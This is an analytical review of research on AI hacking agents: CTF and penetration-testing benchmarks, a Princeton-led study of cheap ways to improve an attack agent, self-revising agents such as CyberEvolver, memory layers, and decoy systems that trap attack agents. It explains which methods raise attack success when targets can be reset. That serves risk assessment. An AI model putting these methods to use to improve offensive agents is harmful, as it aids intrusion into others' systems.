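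Most of these were misread strings. On one challenge, three systems decoded a line of text on the home page, got "I'm a Script Kiddie" in curly brackets, and submitted it. Another system entered a made-up flag into the website as a test, then mistook it for the real flag when the site displayed it, although the system had already found most of the correct route. Some errors came from the scaffolding instead. One program searched the model's output for anything shaped like a flag, found a placeholder and ended the run, even though the model had not treated the placeholder as an answer.

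Switching to a stronger model did not solve the problem. One system still submitted the false flag on the "Script Kiddie" challenge with Claude Opus 4.6, and another did so with GPT-5.2. The tasks had a perfect verifier, since the organisers' check would have rejected all these strings, but the systems relied on their own judgement to decide when to stop. Wei and colleagues' procedure counts an attempt as a success only when the checker confirms the flag. A real intruder has no such checker and has to rely on the kind of judgement that led these systems to submit false flags.

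On a live network, the errors look more ordinary. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested agents and ten professionals on a university network of about 8,000 machines. The paper's own system, ARTEMIS, included a component that checked findings before submission. Two versions of ARTEMIS submitted 11 findings each, of which 82% were valid for one version and 55% for the other. Eight of the ten professionals had no invalid findings. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password because the server had answered "OK", but the server had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen at once.

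An agent can be economical despite false alarms. The version with 55% valid findings cost about $18 an hour and the other $59. Over the ten hours that counted, that comes to roughly $30 per valid finding for the cheaper version and $66 for the other, excluding the cost of sorting out the invalid ones. An attacker who can check findings quickly and quietly might reasonably choose the less accurate agent. The test provides little evidence on whether the checking would stay quiet, because the university's IT staff knew about the exercise and let through actions they would normally have blocked.

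### Why more attempts can't fix a bad signal

Benedikt Stroebl, joint first author of the Princeton-led study, had already worked on what happens when the signal is unreliable. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, separate perfect verifiers, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs, from imperfect ones that sometimes accept a wrong answer. Suppose that each attempt has a chance p of really succeeding and a chance q of failing but passing the check. If the agent tries until something passes, the chance that this result is real is

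p / (p + q)

With p at 10% and q at 5%, one in three accepted results is false. This share doesn't depend on the number of attempts, so a larger budget makes the agent more likely to find something that passes, but doesn't make a passing result more likely to be real.

The researchers tested this on programming tasks, using a short set of tests as the check and a much longer set to find out which programs worked. Weaker models had a larger share of false passes, meaning programs that passed the short set but failed the longer one. For some of these models, even unlimited attempts would not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. When the researchers also deducted points for each false pass, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even assuming computing was free.

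How far this carries over to hacking depends on the consequences of a false success. An attacker with a worthless password usually finds out by trying it and loses some time. The consequences are much worse if the password is bait. The decoy system that Roh and colleagues built plants fake credentials and identifies anyone who uses one as an attacker. It then sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

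Researchers tested decoys against ARTEX, an attack system that criminals have also used. Without decoys, ARTEX broke into 35 of 60 applications. With them, it broke into none in the valid runs, although it had instructions to distrust convenient shortcuts. On 30 of 120 tasks it reported a planted secret as genuine, and in 20 of those cases it had no working exploit. In about half of the runs its exploit worked, but only on the decoy copy.

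These two mistakes would affect an agent that learns from its attempts differently. If its exploit worked on an exact copy, the agent would still learn something correct about the software, but if it found a fake secret by following a lure, it would learn that following lures works. Stroebl and colleagues raise the same concern about training on accepted answers in general, because some of the examples will be wrong and the model may learn to exploit the check's weaknesses. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports a related problem, that wrong answers from stronger models pass a fixed check more often. This is compatible with the earlier result, since stronger models also give fewer wrong answers. But it means that a check's error rate has to be measured again whenever the model changes, which happens each time an agent is trained on its own successes.

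*AgentTrap* (2026) describes a less effective decoy system, which places a decoy beside the real weak point and adapts its responses to what the agent does. Across eight attack agents, it reduced the success rate against the real target only from 95.8% to 79.2%. The agents could still reach the real weak point throughout, whereas the other system moves the attacker away from it.

### Practising on a copy

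If the target allows only one try, the attacker needs practice tasks that resemble it. Wei and colleagues suggest that the attacker could first gather information about the target and then imitate its behaviour offline. This is fairly easy if the target runs a standard program that anyone can download. It is harder if a company wrote its own software, because an outsider sees only how the system responds, which Peng and colleagues describe as "extremely limited" feedback. Gathering the information also means contacting the target, which a careful defender may notice.

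Tests on even a good copy of a target can give misleading results. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) had agents look for flaws in about 25 web applications. The agents set up local copies, tested their findings on them and reported more than 200 flaws. A second round of agents discarded about half, and the researchers still found many false positives when they checked the rest by hand.

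Some of the flaws existed only in the test environment, because the agents had missed settings that differ on the live system. One flaw did expose valuable credentials, but only a developer who already had access could trigger it. In another case, an agent reported that one user could reach another user's data, without realising that both were entitled to see it. More practice in the test environment would not have corrected that mistake, because the agent had misunderstood what the application was for.

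Memory errors often crash a program, and standard tools detect the crash automatically, but a program that is missing a permission check keeps running. Bajaj and colleagues found that running the software filtered out many false findings, and they think agents could write custom checks for flaws like missing permission checks. Automated improvement therefore seems likely to work best on flaws that cause crashes, at least until such custom checks become reliable.

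The Princeton-led team faced an easier version of this problem than an attacker would. Its practice and test tasks came from the same high-school competition, the team balanced the two sets by difficulty, and both came with a flag checker. An attacker imitating a company's network would have to build the tasks and decide what counts as solving them.

### What the study concedes and what it leaves out

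Wei and colleagues accept part of this. They write that stateful targets limit the attacker and that improving an agent beforehand takes a lot of computing, so with a small budget the main danger comes from retries on resettable targets. They ask for separate risk assessments for stateful and resettable environments. On false success signals in hacking, they note only that repeated attempts depend on the verifier's precision.

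The paper's figures for stateful environments should also be read with care. They measure success on the first attempt at the same CTF tasks, which had no account lockouts, address blocking or active defenders, so they describe an agent that gets one try at a passive target.

However, the team says it has "only scratch[ed] the surface" of what attackers could change. A real attacker could give the agent a web browser, read its failures and correct its instructions by hand, or use more advanced training methods. On this view, the measured gains (see the next section) underestimate what a capable attacker could achieve, because of the ban on outside help.

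Outside help can improve an agent, but it doesn't always. Peng and colleagues removed the reference material that six of their systems could consult, and three of the six then scored higher, one of them rising from 42 points to 57. The material often didn't fit the target and led the agent to pursue the wrong weakness. It was useful when it contained a tested method for the exact flaw in question. Changing the model also had mixed results. One system's score rose from 88 to 106 when Claude Opus 4.6 replaced a DeepSeek model, but fell to 74 with GPT-5.2. An attacker with more resources would have to test which of them improve the agent, and that testing would also need a reliable success signal.

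## The Princeton-led experiment on five ways to improve an agent

Wei and colleagues had a reliable success signal for every task, so they could measure how much each change helped. They published the study in May 2025 and later presented it at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They mainly found that an attacker with less than $36 of computing could raise an agent's score on a set of CTF tasks by more than 40%. Their data support this, but nearly all of the increase comes from letting the agent try again.

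### Design

The experiment used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024. Anyone can download it, run it and train it further. The team put the model in scaffolding that researchers at New York University had built for CTF tasks, and removed the tool that let the agent give up.

The main experiments used InterCode CTF. The team dropped ten of the 100 tasks because seven needed servers that were no longer running, two involved images that a text-only model can't see, and one lacked a file. They split the other 90 into 54 development tasks, which the agent could practise on, and 36 test tasks. To make the two sets equally hard, they ran the unchanged agent ten times on every task, sorted the tasks into five groups by success rate, and drew tasks for both sets from each group.

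By default, an attempt could last 20 rounds of action and response. A wrong flag didn't end the attempt, so the agent could keep guessing until it ran out of rounds. Even a score for "one attempt" can therefore include successes that followed several wrong guesses, which a real target might not allow.

The unchanged agent solved 58% of the test tasks on an average attempt. The budget for improving on this was eight H100 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips for eight hours, and it covered all 36 test tasks. Based on the team's cost estimate, which uses Amazon's rental prices, an attacker who spends the whole budget on attempts pays about a dollar per task.

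Only one of the five changes, training the model on its own successes, requires access to the model's weights or to a service that trains a model on the customer's data. The other four could work with any model the attacker can query often enough. Wei describes a "bubble" of risk around a model that grows with the number of ways an attacker can change the agent. He says that training services and repeated queries both enlarge it.

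### The five changes

The simplest change was to allow more attempts. The unchanged agent solved an average of 20.9 of the 36 test tasks on the first attempt, 24.5 within two, 27.1 within five and 29.0 within ten. The second attempt added 3.6 tasks and the tenth only 0.3. Wei and colleagues describe these diminishing returns with a formula from earlier work on repeated attempts, pass@k ≈ exp(a × k^(−b)). With a = −0.54 and b = 0.4, the formula reproduces their results for one to ten attempts to within two percentage points. (They print b as negative, which would make the score fall with each extra attempt.)

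Next, the team raised the limit on rounds within an attempt. Going from 10 rounds to 20 let the agent solve 2.5 more test tasks on one attempt, and going from 20 to 30 added 1.1. The team tried limits of up to 80 rounds, but the gains stopped at 40. Some runs got stuck in a loop. In one with a limit of 60, the agent produced the same output from the fifth round on. On the harder NYU CTF benchmark, raising the limit from 10 rounds to 30 cut the number of tasks on which the agent ran out of rounds from 131 to 73 out of 200, but total failures fell only from 194.9 to 193.2. Longer attempts more often ended in output that the scaffolding couldn't read, or reached the limit on how much text the model can take in at once.

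The third change was to revise the task prompt after each failure. The same model read the record of the failed attempt and wrote advice, which the scaffolding added to the task description for the next attempt. This took one extra model call per attempt. After ten attempts, the agent had solved 29.3 of the 36 tasks. The team concluded that prompt revision had the "highest risk potential" of the five changes because it made the agent's search more efficient than plain repetition did.

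For self-training, the team ran the agent once through the 54 development tasks and kept the records of its 33 successes. They split these into 181 examples and trained the model on them for 5 or 10 epochs (passes through the examples). They report that the 5-epoch model beat the original on the test tasks at every number of attempts, which they found surprising with so little data. Training for 10 epochs raised the single-attempt score on the development tasks, as expected, since the model had trained on successful solutions to many of them. With more attempts, that model did worse on both sets because its attempts had become too alike, so an extra attempt was less likely to try something new.

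The last change was to the workflow, the way the agent organises its work. A second copy of the model proposed a new workflow, received its score on the development tasks, and then proposed another. The search found better workflows than the original but progressed erratically. The team attributes this to the feedback, which was a single average score for each workflow and didn't show why attempts failed. They ran each workflow five times and reported the best average, which tends to be partly luck when the averages are noisy.

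### Where the 40% comes from

A relative increase of more than 40% from 0.58 means a final score above 0.81. This agrees with the team's count of failed tasks, which averaged 6.7 out of 36 after ten attempts with revised prompts, a score of 0.814. The conference abstract also gives the increase as "more than 40%" but omits the final score. In absolute terms, the score rises by 23 percentage points, and the share of failed tasks drops from 42% to 19%.

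However, the baseline is based on one attempt and the final score on ten. After ten attempts, the unchanged agent left 7.0 tasks unsolved and scored 0.806, already 39% above the baseline. Revising the prompt added less than one percentage point to the score.

The fairer comparison is between the two methods at the same number of attempts:

| Attempts | Unsolved, plain attempts | Unsolved, revised prompts | Advantage of revision |
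| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15.08 | 16.20 | −1.12 |
| 2 | 11.51 | 11.20 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 10.14 | 9.50 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 8.86 | 8.00 | 0.86 |
| 7 | 7.98 | 7.40 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 6.99 | 6.70 | 0.29 |

The advantage of revision is largest at five attempts, where it is 0.86 of a task (2.4 percentage points), and then it shrinks. That would make sense if the advice mainly led the agent sooner to some solutions it would have found anyway.

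The two columns in the first row should match, because on the first attempt the agent has no failure to learn from and is unchanged in both. Instead they differ by 1.1 tasks, more than the two methods differ at any later point. Chance probably doesn't explain this gap, because the two sets of results agree almost exactly on four of the six kinds of failure that the team counted. It seems more likely that the team counted the same runs in two slightly different ways. If so, the later rows could be off by a similar amount in either direction, and we couldn't tell from them whether revision beats plain repetition.

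The mismatch also affects the comparison that Wei and colleagues make in their appendix. They report that revision cut the number of unsolved tasks by 58.6% and repetition by 53.6%, but they measure the first reduction from 16.20 and the second from 15.08. If both start from 15.08, revision's reduction is 55.6%. (They also give 7.29 as the number left by plain repetition, which is the result for nine attempts. The percentage is correct for ten.)

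Their explanation of why revision works has a similar weakness. Failures from badly formatted output fell from 2.9 tasks to 0.2 over the ten attempts, which they take as a sign that revised prompts make the agent follow the required format. But without revision, the same failures fell from 2.4 to 0.1. Failures from running out of rounds fell from 7.3 to 3.1 with revision and from 6.7 to 2.8 without. Both kinds become rarer as the agent solves more tasks, whatever the method. Revision did reduce three other kinds of failure slightly more than repetition did, but the difference was never more than about a third of a task. Loops fell from 0.9 tasks to 0.6 with revision (0.9 to 0.8 with repetition), runs of wrong flags from 1.3 to 0.5 (1.3 to 0.7), and failures from too much text for the model to take in from 3.7 to 2.3 (3.7 to 2.6).

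### The same money instead of the same number of attempts

Revising prompts uses more compute per attempt than plain retrying, which matters to an attacker with a limited budget. The team estimates that eight GPU-hours allow at most 15 attempts with revised prompts or 33 plain ones. Plain attempts use less compute partly because the agent skips any task it has already solved. Raising the limit on rounds also uses more compute, and at 50 rounds per attempt the same budget allows only 5 attempts.

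The formula for diminishing returns, with the same values of a and b as before, gives a rough estimate of 0.87 for the score after 33 plain attempts. Prompt revision was solving 0.2 to 0.3 more tasks with each further attempt by the end of the experiment, so five more attempts would bring its score to about 0.85 at best. On these figures, an attacker would do slightly better by ignoring the failures and trying again than by revising the prompt.

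This contradicts the team's ranking, but it depends on extending a curve to more than three times the number of attempts used to fit it. The curve may flatten sooner, because the unchanged agent failed seven of the test tasks in all ten attempts and may be unable to solve some of them. Checking directly would take at least 33 runs of each task, and the team's default was 12. Still, the team ranks prompt revision above plain repetition, as Wei does in his summary for general readers, based on a difference that is tiny at equal attempts and may reverse at equal cost.

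### What a single attempt gains

An attacker who gets only one try at a target can still raise the limit on rounds, train the model or change the workflow. The team's counts of failed tasks show how much each of these methods achieved on a single attempt. The computing column combines the team's estimates for the separate steps.

| Agent | Unsolved test tasks, one attempt | GPU-hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
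| Unchanged, 20 rounds | 16.2 | none extra |
| Limit of 30 rounds | 15.1 | under 2.5 |
| Self-trained, 5 epochs | 16.8 | 7.1 |
| Self-trained, 10 epochs | 16.6 | about 11 |
| New workflow, 2 search steps | 13.2 | about 5.5 |
| New workflow, 9 search steps | 13.4 | about 20 |

Some of these differences are small enough to be luck, and the team's data can be used to estimate how much results vary by chance. Suppose the agent solves a given task with probability p. The variance of the result of one attempt is p(1 − p), which is also the expected gain from a second attempt, since the agent has to fail first and then succeed. A second plain attempt solved 3.57 more tasks, so the number of tasks solved in one run has a variance of about 3.57 and a standard deviation of about 1.9. The standard deviation is 0.6 for an average over ten runs and 0.85 for an average over five.

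By this standard, self-training had no detectable effect. The trained models left slightly more tasks unsolved than the original, but the difference is well within chance. This conflicts with the team's statement that the 5-epoch model consistently outperformed the original, and they don't comment on the discrepancy. They also say that self-training reduced format errors by 17%, but that is true only of the 10-epoch model, which got stuck in loops twice as often. After 5 epochs, format errors rose from 2.9 tasks to 3.5.

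The cost figure for self-training is also somewhat low, because it covers only collecting the successes once, training once and testing once. It leaves out the experiments that showed the team which of two ways to split the records into examples worked better. An attacker starting from scratch would have to pay for such experiments too.

Training on successful attempts may still work. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* reports gains of up to 11.6 percentage points on the same three benchmarks after training on 486 verified successes, nearly 15 times as many. But that project aimed to build better agents and had no rule against outside help, so its results are a poor guide to what a model can learn from its own attempts alone.

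The workflow search has the best evidence of a lasting improvement. The agent solved three more tasks on one attempt, a difference nearly three times its standard deviation. The gain is less convincing against the other count for the unchanged agent, 15.1 unsolved tasks, which reduces it to 1.9 tasks. The relative gain is 9% over the published baseline of 0.58, or 15% over the 0.55 implied by the higher failure count.

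The new workflows nearly eliminated format errors and loops. But they also raised the number of tasks on which the agent ran out of rounds, from 7.3 to 9.4, so some tasks that used to fail because of format errors or loops now failed because the agent ran out of rounds. The search made no visible progress between the second step and the ninth, and the extra steps would have taken it far beyond the eight-hour budget.

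An attacker could combine a better workflow with many attempts, and the gains might add up. The experiment provides little evidence on this because self-training or a workflow search left enough budget for at most three more attempts.

### How far the numbers carry

Wei and colleagues calculated 95% intervals for their scores by resampling the runs of each task 5,000 times while keeping the set of tasks fixed. They kept it fixed because every version of the agent faced the same tasks, so differences in difficulty can't favour one version over another. That is sensible for comparing versions on these 36 tasks, but the intervals leave out the uncertainty about how the agent would do on different tasks, which someone assessing its risk would want to know.

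This uncertainty is large because there are only 36 tasks, so each one is worth 2.8 percentage points. If they were a random sample from a larger collection, a score of 0.81 would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way. But they all come from one school competition, where no defender was watching, so they are not a random sample of what an attacker would meet.

The result depends on the choice of tasks, as the two harder benchmarks show. With a limit of 20 rounds, the unchanged agent solved an average of 2.6 of the 40 Cybench tasks and 6.5 of the 200 NYU CTF tasks on one attempt. Raising the limit to 30 rounds changed these averages to 2.5 and 6.8. The team reports that scores on both benchmarks rose with more attempts. They tested the other three changes only on InterCode, and the 40% applies only there.

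The Qwen model was weak even for its time. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports top Cybench scores of 10% in early 2024 and 82% in November 2025, six months after the Princeton-led paper appeared. Testers used different scaffolding and numbers of attempts, so these scores aren't strictly comparable with Qwen's 6.5%, but the gap is too large for those differences to matter much.

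A stronger model might gain more or less than Qwen did. It might make better use of its own failures, since writing useful advice requires understanding what went wrong, and Qwen may not have been good enough at that. But a stronger model has less room to improve on easy tasks. An agent that starts with a score above about 0.71 can't gain 40%, however much compute the attacker uses, because the maximum score is 1. The 40% figure applies only to this model on these tasks.

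### Which conclusions hold up

Some of these objections matter less than they seem to, because the team's stated aim was only to show that simple methods and a small budget can produce gains in several ways. They deliberately chose a very small budget. For that purpose, using an old model or easy tasks is not a serious weakness. The rise from 21 solved tasks to 29, for about a dollar per task, is enough to prove that a score for a single attempt can badly understate what an attacker would get from the same agent. This conclusion holds wherever the attacker can reset the target and check the result.

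The experiment is good evidence that attackers can get more out of an agent by running more attempts, but only weak evidence for self-improvement in the strict sense, where the agent itself learns to attack better. Of the two methods that make a lasting change to the agent, workflow search solved two or three more of the 36 tasks, and self-training produced no gain that can be confirmed from the failure counts. Prompt revision did about as well as plain repetition.

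## Whether later self-improving agents confirm the gains

In the Princeton-led study, revising the prompt after each failure did about as well as trying again without revising it. That left open whether an attack agent can gain more by learning from its failures than by making extra attempts. Research from 2026 suggests that it can while it keeps working on the same target, but there is much less evidence that what it learns helps it against a new one.

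### The same number of attempts, with and without revision

In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent that revises its own scaffolding after each failure can solve tasks that the unchanged agent fails no matter how often it tries. Their system, CyberEvolver, starts afresh on each target and does not change the model's weights. They tested it with four open models: DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-235B.

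The tasks came from three benchmarks. NYU CTF was also one of Wei and colleagues' benchmarks. AutoPenBench has 33 penetration-testing scenarios, and CVE-Bench has 40 tasks built on flaws in real software. The team ran CVE-Bench twice, once with a description of the flaw ("one-day") and once without ("zero-day").

For comparison, the unchanged agent made 16 separate attempts at every target. The self-revising agent could make at most 16, so neither had more chances than the other. These are averages over the four models:

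| Test | One plain attempt | 16 plain attempts | Up to 16 attempts with revision | Gain from revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NYU CTF | 19% | 26% | 38% | +12 |
| AutoPenBench | 32% | 45% | 66% | +21 |
| CVE-Bench, zero-day | 15% | 17% | 31% | +14 |
| CVE-Bench, one-day | 19% | 31% | 38% | +7 |

Across all 16 combinations of model and test, the unchanged agent solved 21% of tasks in one attempt, 28% within four attempts and 29% within 16. With revision, the agent solved 43%. Repetition therefore accounts for about 8 percentage points of the rise and revision for 13.6, whereas almost all of the rise in the Princeton-led experiment came from repetition. Revision helped in every combination, by 5 to 39 points.

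The larger gains are unlikely to be due to luck. On the zero-day tasks, the unchanged agent with Qwen3-235B solved 6 of 40 targets and failed all 16 attempts at each of the other 34, for a total of 544 failures. Its chance of success per attempt on those 34 was therefore probably no more than about 0.6%, or three successes in another 544 attempts. With revision, the agent solved at least seven of them. The smallest gains are less certain, since 5 points on CVE-Bench is only two targets.

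Fan and colleagues also report that revision used 17.5% fewer tokens than 16 plain attempts. An attacker might not get that saving, because the self-revising agent stopped as soon as it solved a target, while the unchanged agent made all 16 attempts even at targets it had solved on the first. Someone retrying against a real target would also stop after succeeding. That would eliminate roughly a quarter of the plain attempts, and the two approaches would then use about as many tokens as each other.

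The comparison has other weaknesses. The team deliberately started from a very simple agent, so part of the gain may be what a competent designer would have added by hand. But CyberEvolver also beat the best human-designed agent in every combination, by 14 points on average, although those agents had four attempts instead of 16. The single-agent baselines were also limited to 30 steps per attempt. Newer models can make good use of much longer attempts, so one long attempt might have been a stronger baseline than 16 short ones.

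Other ways of learning from failure did worse than CyberEvolver with the same number of attempts. Using ACE, a general-purpose method that collects written advice, Kimi K2.5 built up separate advice for each target over 16 rounds. It scored 43% on NYU CTF, compared with 40% for 16 plain attempts, and 28% on the zero-day tasks, compared with 20%. On AutoPenBench it scored 55%, below the 61% for plain attempts. HGM, a method designed for coding agents, scored 25% on the zero-day tasks, compared with 38% for CyberEvolver.

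An equal-budget test outside security had a similar result to CyberEvolver. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), GPT-5 proposed ideas for a machine-learning research task. From the second round on, ideas that built on earlier results beat the best of an equal number of independent ones.

### Does anything carry over to the next target?

CyberEvolver's gains are all on the target the agent had just failed on. An attacker using it needs a target that can be reset and a reliable signal of success, and must pay for the revisions again each time. In that respect it is more like the Princeton-led team's prompt revision than that team's self-training. Fan and colleagues did not test whether a revised agent does better on other targets, and they say existing benchmarks group tasks too coarsely to show this.

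One comparison comes close, though. In its usual form, ACE builds a single body of advice from many targets and applies it to all of them. With four attempts per target, this version did better than four plain attempts in 6 of the 16 combinations, worse in 9 and the same in one, and its average was about 2 points lower. (The paper compares ACE's four attempts with 16 plain ones, which makes the shortfall look larger, at 3.4 points.) The largest losses were on AutoPenBench, where DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2.5 each scored about 14 points lower with the shared advice.

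Most published security agents don't attempt this kind of learning. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* covers 100 peer-reviewed papers from January 2023 to March 2026, and in 32 of them the agent learns from feedback within a session. Three papers describe agents that store successful attempts for later tasks, and two describe agents whose results go into training data. Cyber-Zero is in both groups, so the total is four papers. Ten papers use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good outcomes, but these include systems for network defence and software testing.

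The survey's count of four attack agents that learn from experience may be too high. One of them, Cyber-Zero, trains on attempts that its designers reconstructed from people's published CTF solutions, not on its own attempts. Another manages security for 6G networks. But the survey also leaves out at least one system that seems to qualify. It describes CurriculumPT, a penetration-testing system, as saving successful strategies and reusing them in later tasks, yet counts it only under learning within a session.

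The survey's figures on memory are consistent with this. Long-term memory appears in 57 of the papers, but only seven describe an agent that explicitly writes new entries. Many of these memories are reference material, such as tool manuals and lists of known vulnerabilities, which the agent looks up but doesn't add to. The survey excludes preprints, so it will have missed some of the newest work, and CyberEvolver appeared after its cut-off date.

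### How much of a gain from memory is chance?

*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues at Salesforce, 2026) is the most careful test of whether lessons carry over. It gave agents long series of ordinary web-browsing tasks, such as finding a product in an online shop, rather than hacking tasks. After each task, a model wrote notes, and the scaffolding supplied earlier notes with later tasks. The study tested two published methods on 1,989 tasks from three benchmarks, using GPT-5-mini. Agent Workflow Memory records procedures from successful tasks, while ReasoningBank draws more general lessons from both successes and failures.

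They ran each series three times, whereas earlier studies had usually reported a single run. They also told the note-writing model whether each job had succeeded, so the notes were based on better feedback than many intruders would have.

On WebArena, the best known of the three benchmarks, the agent completed 54.8% of 812 tasks without notes, 56.3% with ReasoningBank, and 54.1% with Agent Workflow Memory. ReasoningBank's 1.5-point gain could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). After three more runs of each version, the gain was about the same size and still not significant by the usual threshold (p = 0.07).

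With the tasks shuffled into two random orders, ReasoningBank scored 49.8% and 50.7%, on average 4.5 points below the agent with no notes. The benchmark's default order puts many easy tasks first, so the agent can collect sound lessons before it meets hard tasks. Task order matters a great deal for an office assistant that takes requests as they come, but less for an attacker, who can decide what an agent practises on.

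Task order did not always matter this much. On VisualWebArena, where tasks also involve images, ReasoningBank scored slightly above the agent without notes in all three orders. On a set of business-software tasks, an older method called Synapse raised the score from 29.7% to 33.2%, a larger gain than either of the two main methods achieved on any benchmark.

Ye and colleagues also report that memory made results less predictable, but their evidence is mixed. On one group of 180 WebArena tasks, the best and worst of three runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and by 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. The spread grew in 17 of 24 comparisons with GPT-5-mini, but in only 12 of 24 with two other models, no more than expected by chance. It is safer to conclude that runs differ a lot with or without memory, so a single run can't establish a gain of a few points.

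Some notes were wrong, or right only by accident. When a map website failed to load, one agent estimated the distance between two places with a formula for the shortest path over a sphere. The estimate was occasionally close enough to pass, so the method went into the notes and the agent used it again on later tasks. Giving the note-writing model more information, including the scoring rules, raised ReasoningBank's score from 49.8% to 52.7% in one of the shuffled orders, which was still below the score without notes.

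A similar problem affects agents that keep any change that raises their score on a fixed set of tasks. Some increases are due to luck, and the more changes an agent tries, the more lucky ones it will find. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that with existing methods, up to 20.7% of accepted changes were not real improvements. This is a particular problem for lasting changes. CyberEvolver is less exposed because it counts a target as solved only when the success check confirms it.

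Some of the evidence on lasting changes is more encouraging. In *SelfSearch* (2026), coding agents repeatedly revised themselves. When they could read records of earlier rounds, their final versions scored 2.1 points higher with a GPT model and 2.9 points higher with a DeepSeek model. These gains are much smaller than CyberEvolver's gain on single targets.

### A memory layer in two penetration-testing systems

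*Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) tested memory in attacks on practice machines, using two generations of PentestGPT. In the older one, Kimi K2.5 plans the attack and a person types in the commands without making any decisions. The newer one runs on its own with Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model. The team added a memory layer to both. It records which parts of the target the agent has already examined and makes that record available when the agent plans its next step.

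| Target | Older system | Newer system | Newer system with memory layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metasploitable 2 | 5 of 5 runs | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| Bob | 0 of 1 (7 of 14 steps) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Tr0ll | 0 of 2 (9 and 7 of 14 steps) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The team tested the memory layer in the older system only on Metasploitable 2, where the system succeeded in all five attempts, as it had without the layer. The finding that memory improved neither system is weaker than it sounds, because in every case where the team added the layer, the system had already succeeded every time without it, so its success rate could not rise.

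The layer slowed the older system. The number of cycles stayed at 2.4, but the model's reasoning time per cycle rose from 99 to 287 seconds. In the newer system, the average number of planning decisions on Tr0ll fell from 9.0 to 6.3 and the cost from $3.60 to $3.04, but the researchers don't credit the layer with this. They had only three runs of each version, and on Bob the cost of runs without the layer ranged from $1.84 to $10.28. The layer was also supposed to stop the agent from repeating earlier exploration, which the agent never did on Tr0ll, even without the layer.

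The memory in this experiment also starts empty in every run, so the study doesn't test self-evolution in the strict sense.

It does offer some evidence on why these agents fail. Lovelace and colleagues read the records of the older system's three failed runs. In each, the agent found information that pointed to a way forward but didn't use it, and kept trying variations of something that wasn't working. In one run on Tr0ll, the agent repeated an analysis as though it had forgotten the first one, and the layer might have helped with that. But the agent finally got stuck in that run because it misread a later finding.

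The team then ran the newer system three times on Enigma, a longer target, using Claude Opus 5 and no memory layer. All three runs used up their 60 planning decisions without taking control of the machine. The agent never repeated a task with the same objective, but it kept examining the same parts of the target in finer detail and rarely tried to break in. The researchers suspect that planning limits these agents more than memory does, but this is still a guess based on three failures by the older system and three exploratory runs by the newer one.

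### Better models or better learning

The newer PentestGPT completed attacks that the older one couldn't, but its model, scaffolding, degree of autonomy and method of storing information had all changed. Lovelace and colleagues say they can't tell which of these changes produced the improvement. They propose running several models in the same framework.

The CyberEvolver results allow a version of that test, because Fan and colleagues ran four models on the same tasks with and without self-revision. Averaging each model's scores over the four tests gives:

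| Model | 16 plain attempts | Up to 16 attempts with revision | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.8% | 39.5% | +17.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 28.1% | 41.8% | +13.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.6% | 38.4% | +9.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 39.4% | 52.5% | +13.1 |

Letting the weakest model revise its scaffolding adds 17.7 points, about as much as replacing it with the strongest model, which adds 17.6. Revision brings all three weaker models to about the level that Kimi K2.5 reaches without it. Much of Qwen3-235B's gain comes from AutoPenBench, but the two effects remain similar without that benchmark, at 10.5 points for revision and 11.4 for the better model.

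Kimi K2.5 gained about as much from revision as the average model did, so these four models show no sign that the benefit disappears as models get better. But they came out within a year of one another, and none is close to the strongest models of late 2026.

The strongest models may gain less from rewriting their own scaffolding. *Cochise* (2026), a paper on penetration-testing software, cites earlier findings that extra layers of scaffolding help smaller models attack networks of several machines, while frontier models do well with very simple scaffolding. This evidence is indirect, because people designed the scaffolding in those studies and it stayed fixed.

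In the web-browsing study, the choice of model affected scores far more than memory did. With the same scaffolding and no notes, GPT-OSS-120B completed 40.6% of the WebArena tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro 49.0% and GPT-5-mini 54.8%, a range of 14 points. Adding ReasoningBank's memory changed these scores by −5 to +2 points, depending on the model and the order of tasks.

Ye and colleagues also point out that their agent scored 55.3% without notes on a subset of 684 tasks, which matches the 53.9% that ReasoningBank reported with notes. They suggest that memory helps less when the agent is already strong, but the two results come from different models and different scaffolding. When they used Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same model as ReasoningBank, the notes added only 2.0 points, compared with 7.2 in the original report. A newer model can't explain that smaller gain, but different scaffolding, a different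 selection of tasks or a lucky first result could.

Results from programming tests show that scaffolding and models both matter a lot. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), one coding agent scored 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% with Claude Opus 4, while GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8% depending on its scaffolding. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 45.9% with one set of scaffolding and 55.4% with another. People designed most of that scaffolding, so the figures show how much changing it can improve scores, but not how much of that improvement an agent can find by itself.

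Most of the rise in attack agents' abilities over the past two years has probably come from better base models. No gain reported in the research on self-improving attack agents comes near the 72-point rise in the best Cybench score between early 2024 and late 2025. But attackers who are limited to open models can't rely on the next frontier release, and self-revision can help them as much as a substantially better model would, if they can reset the target.

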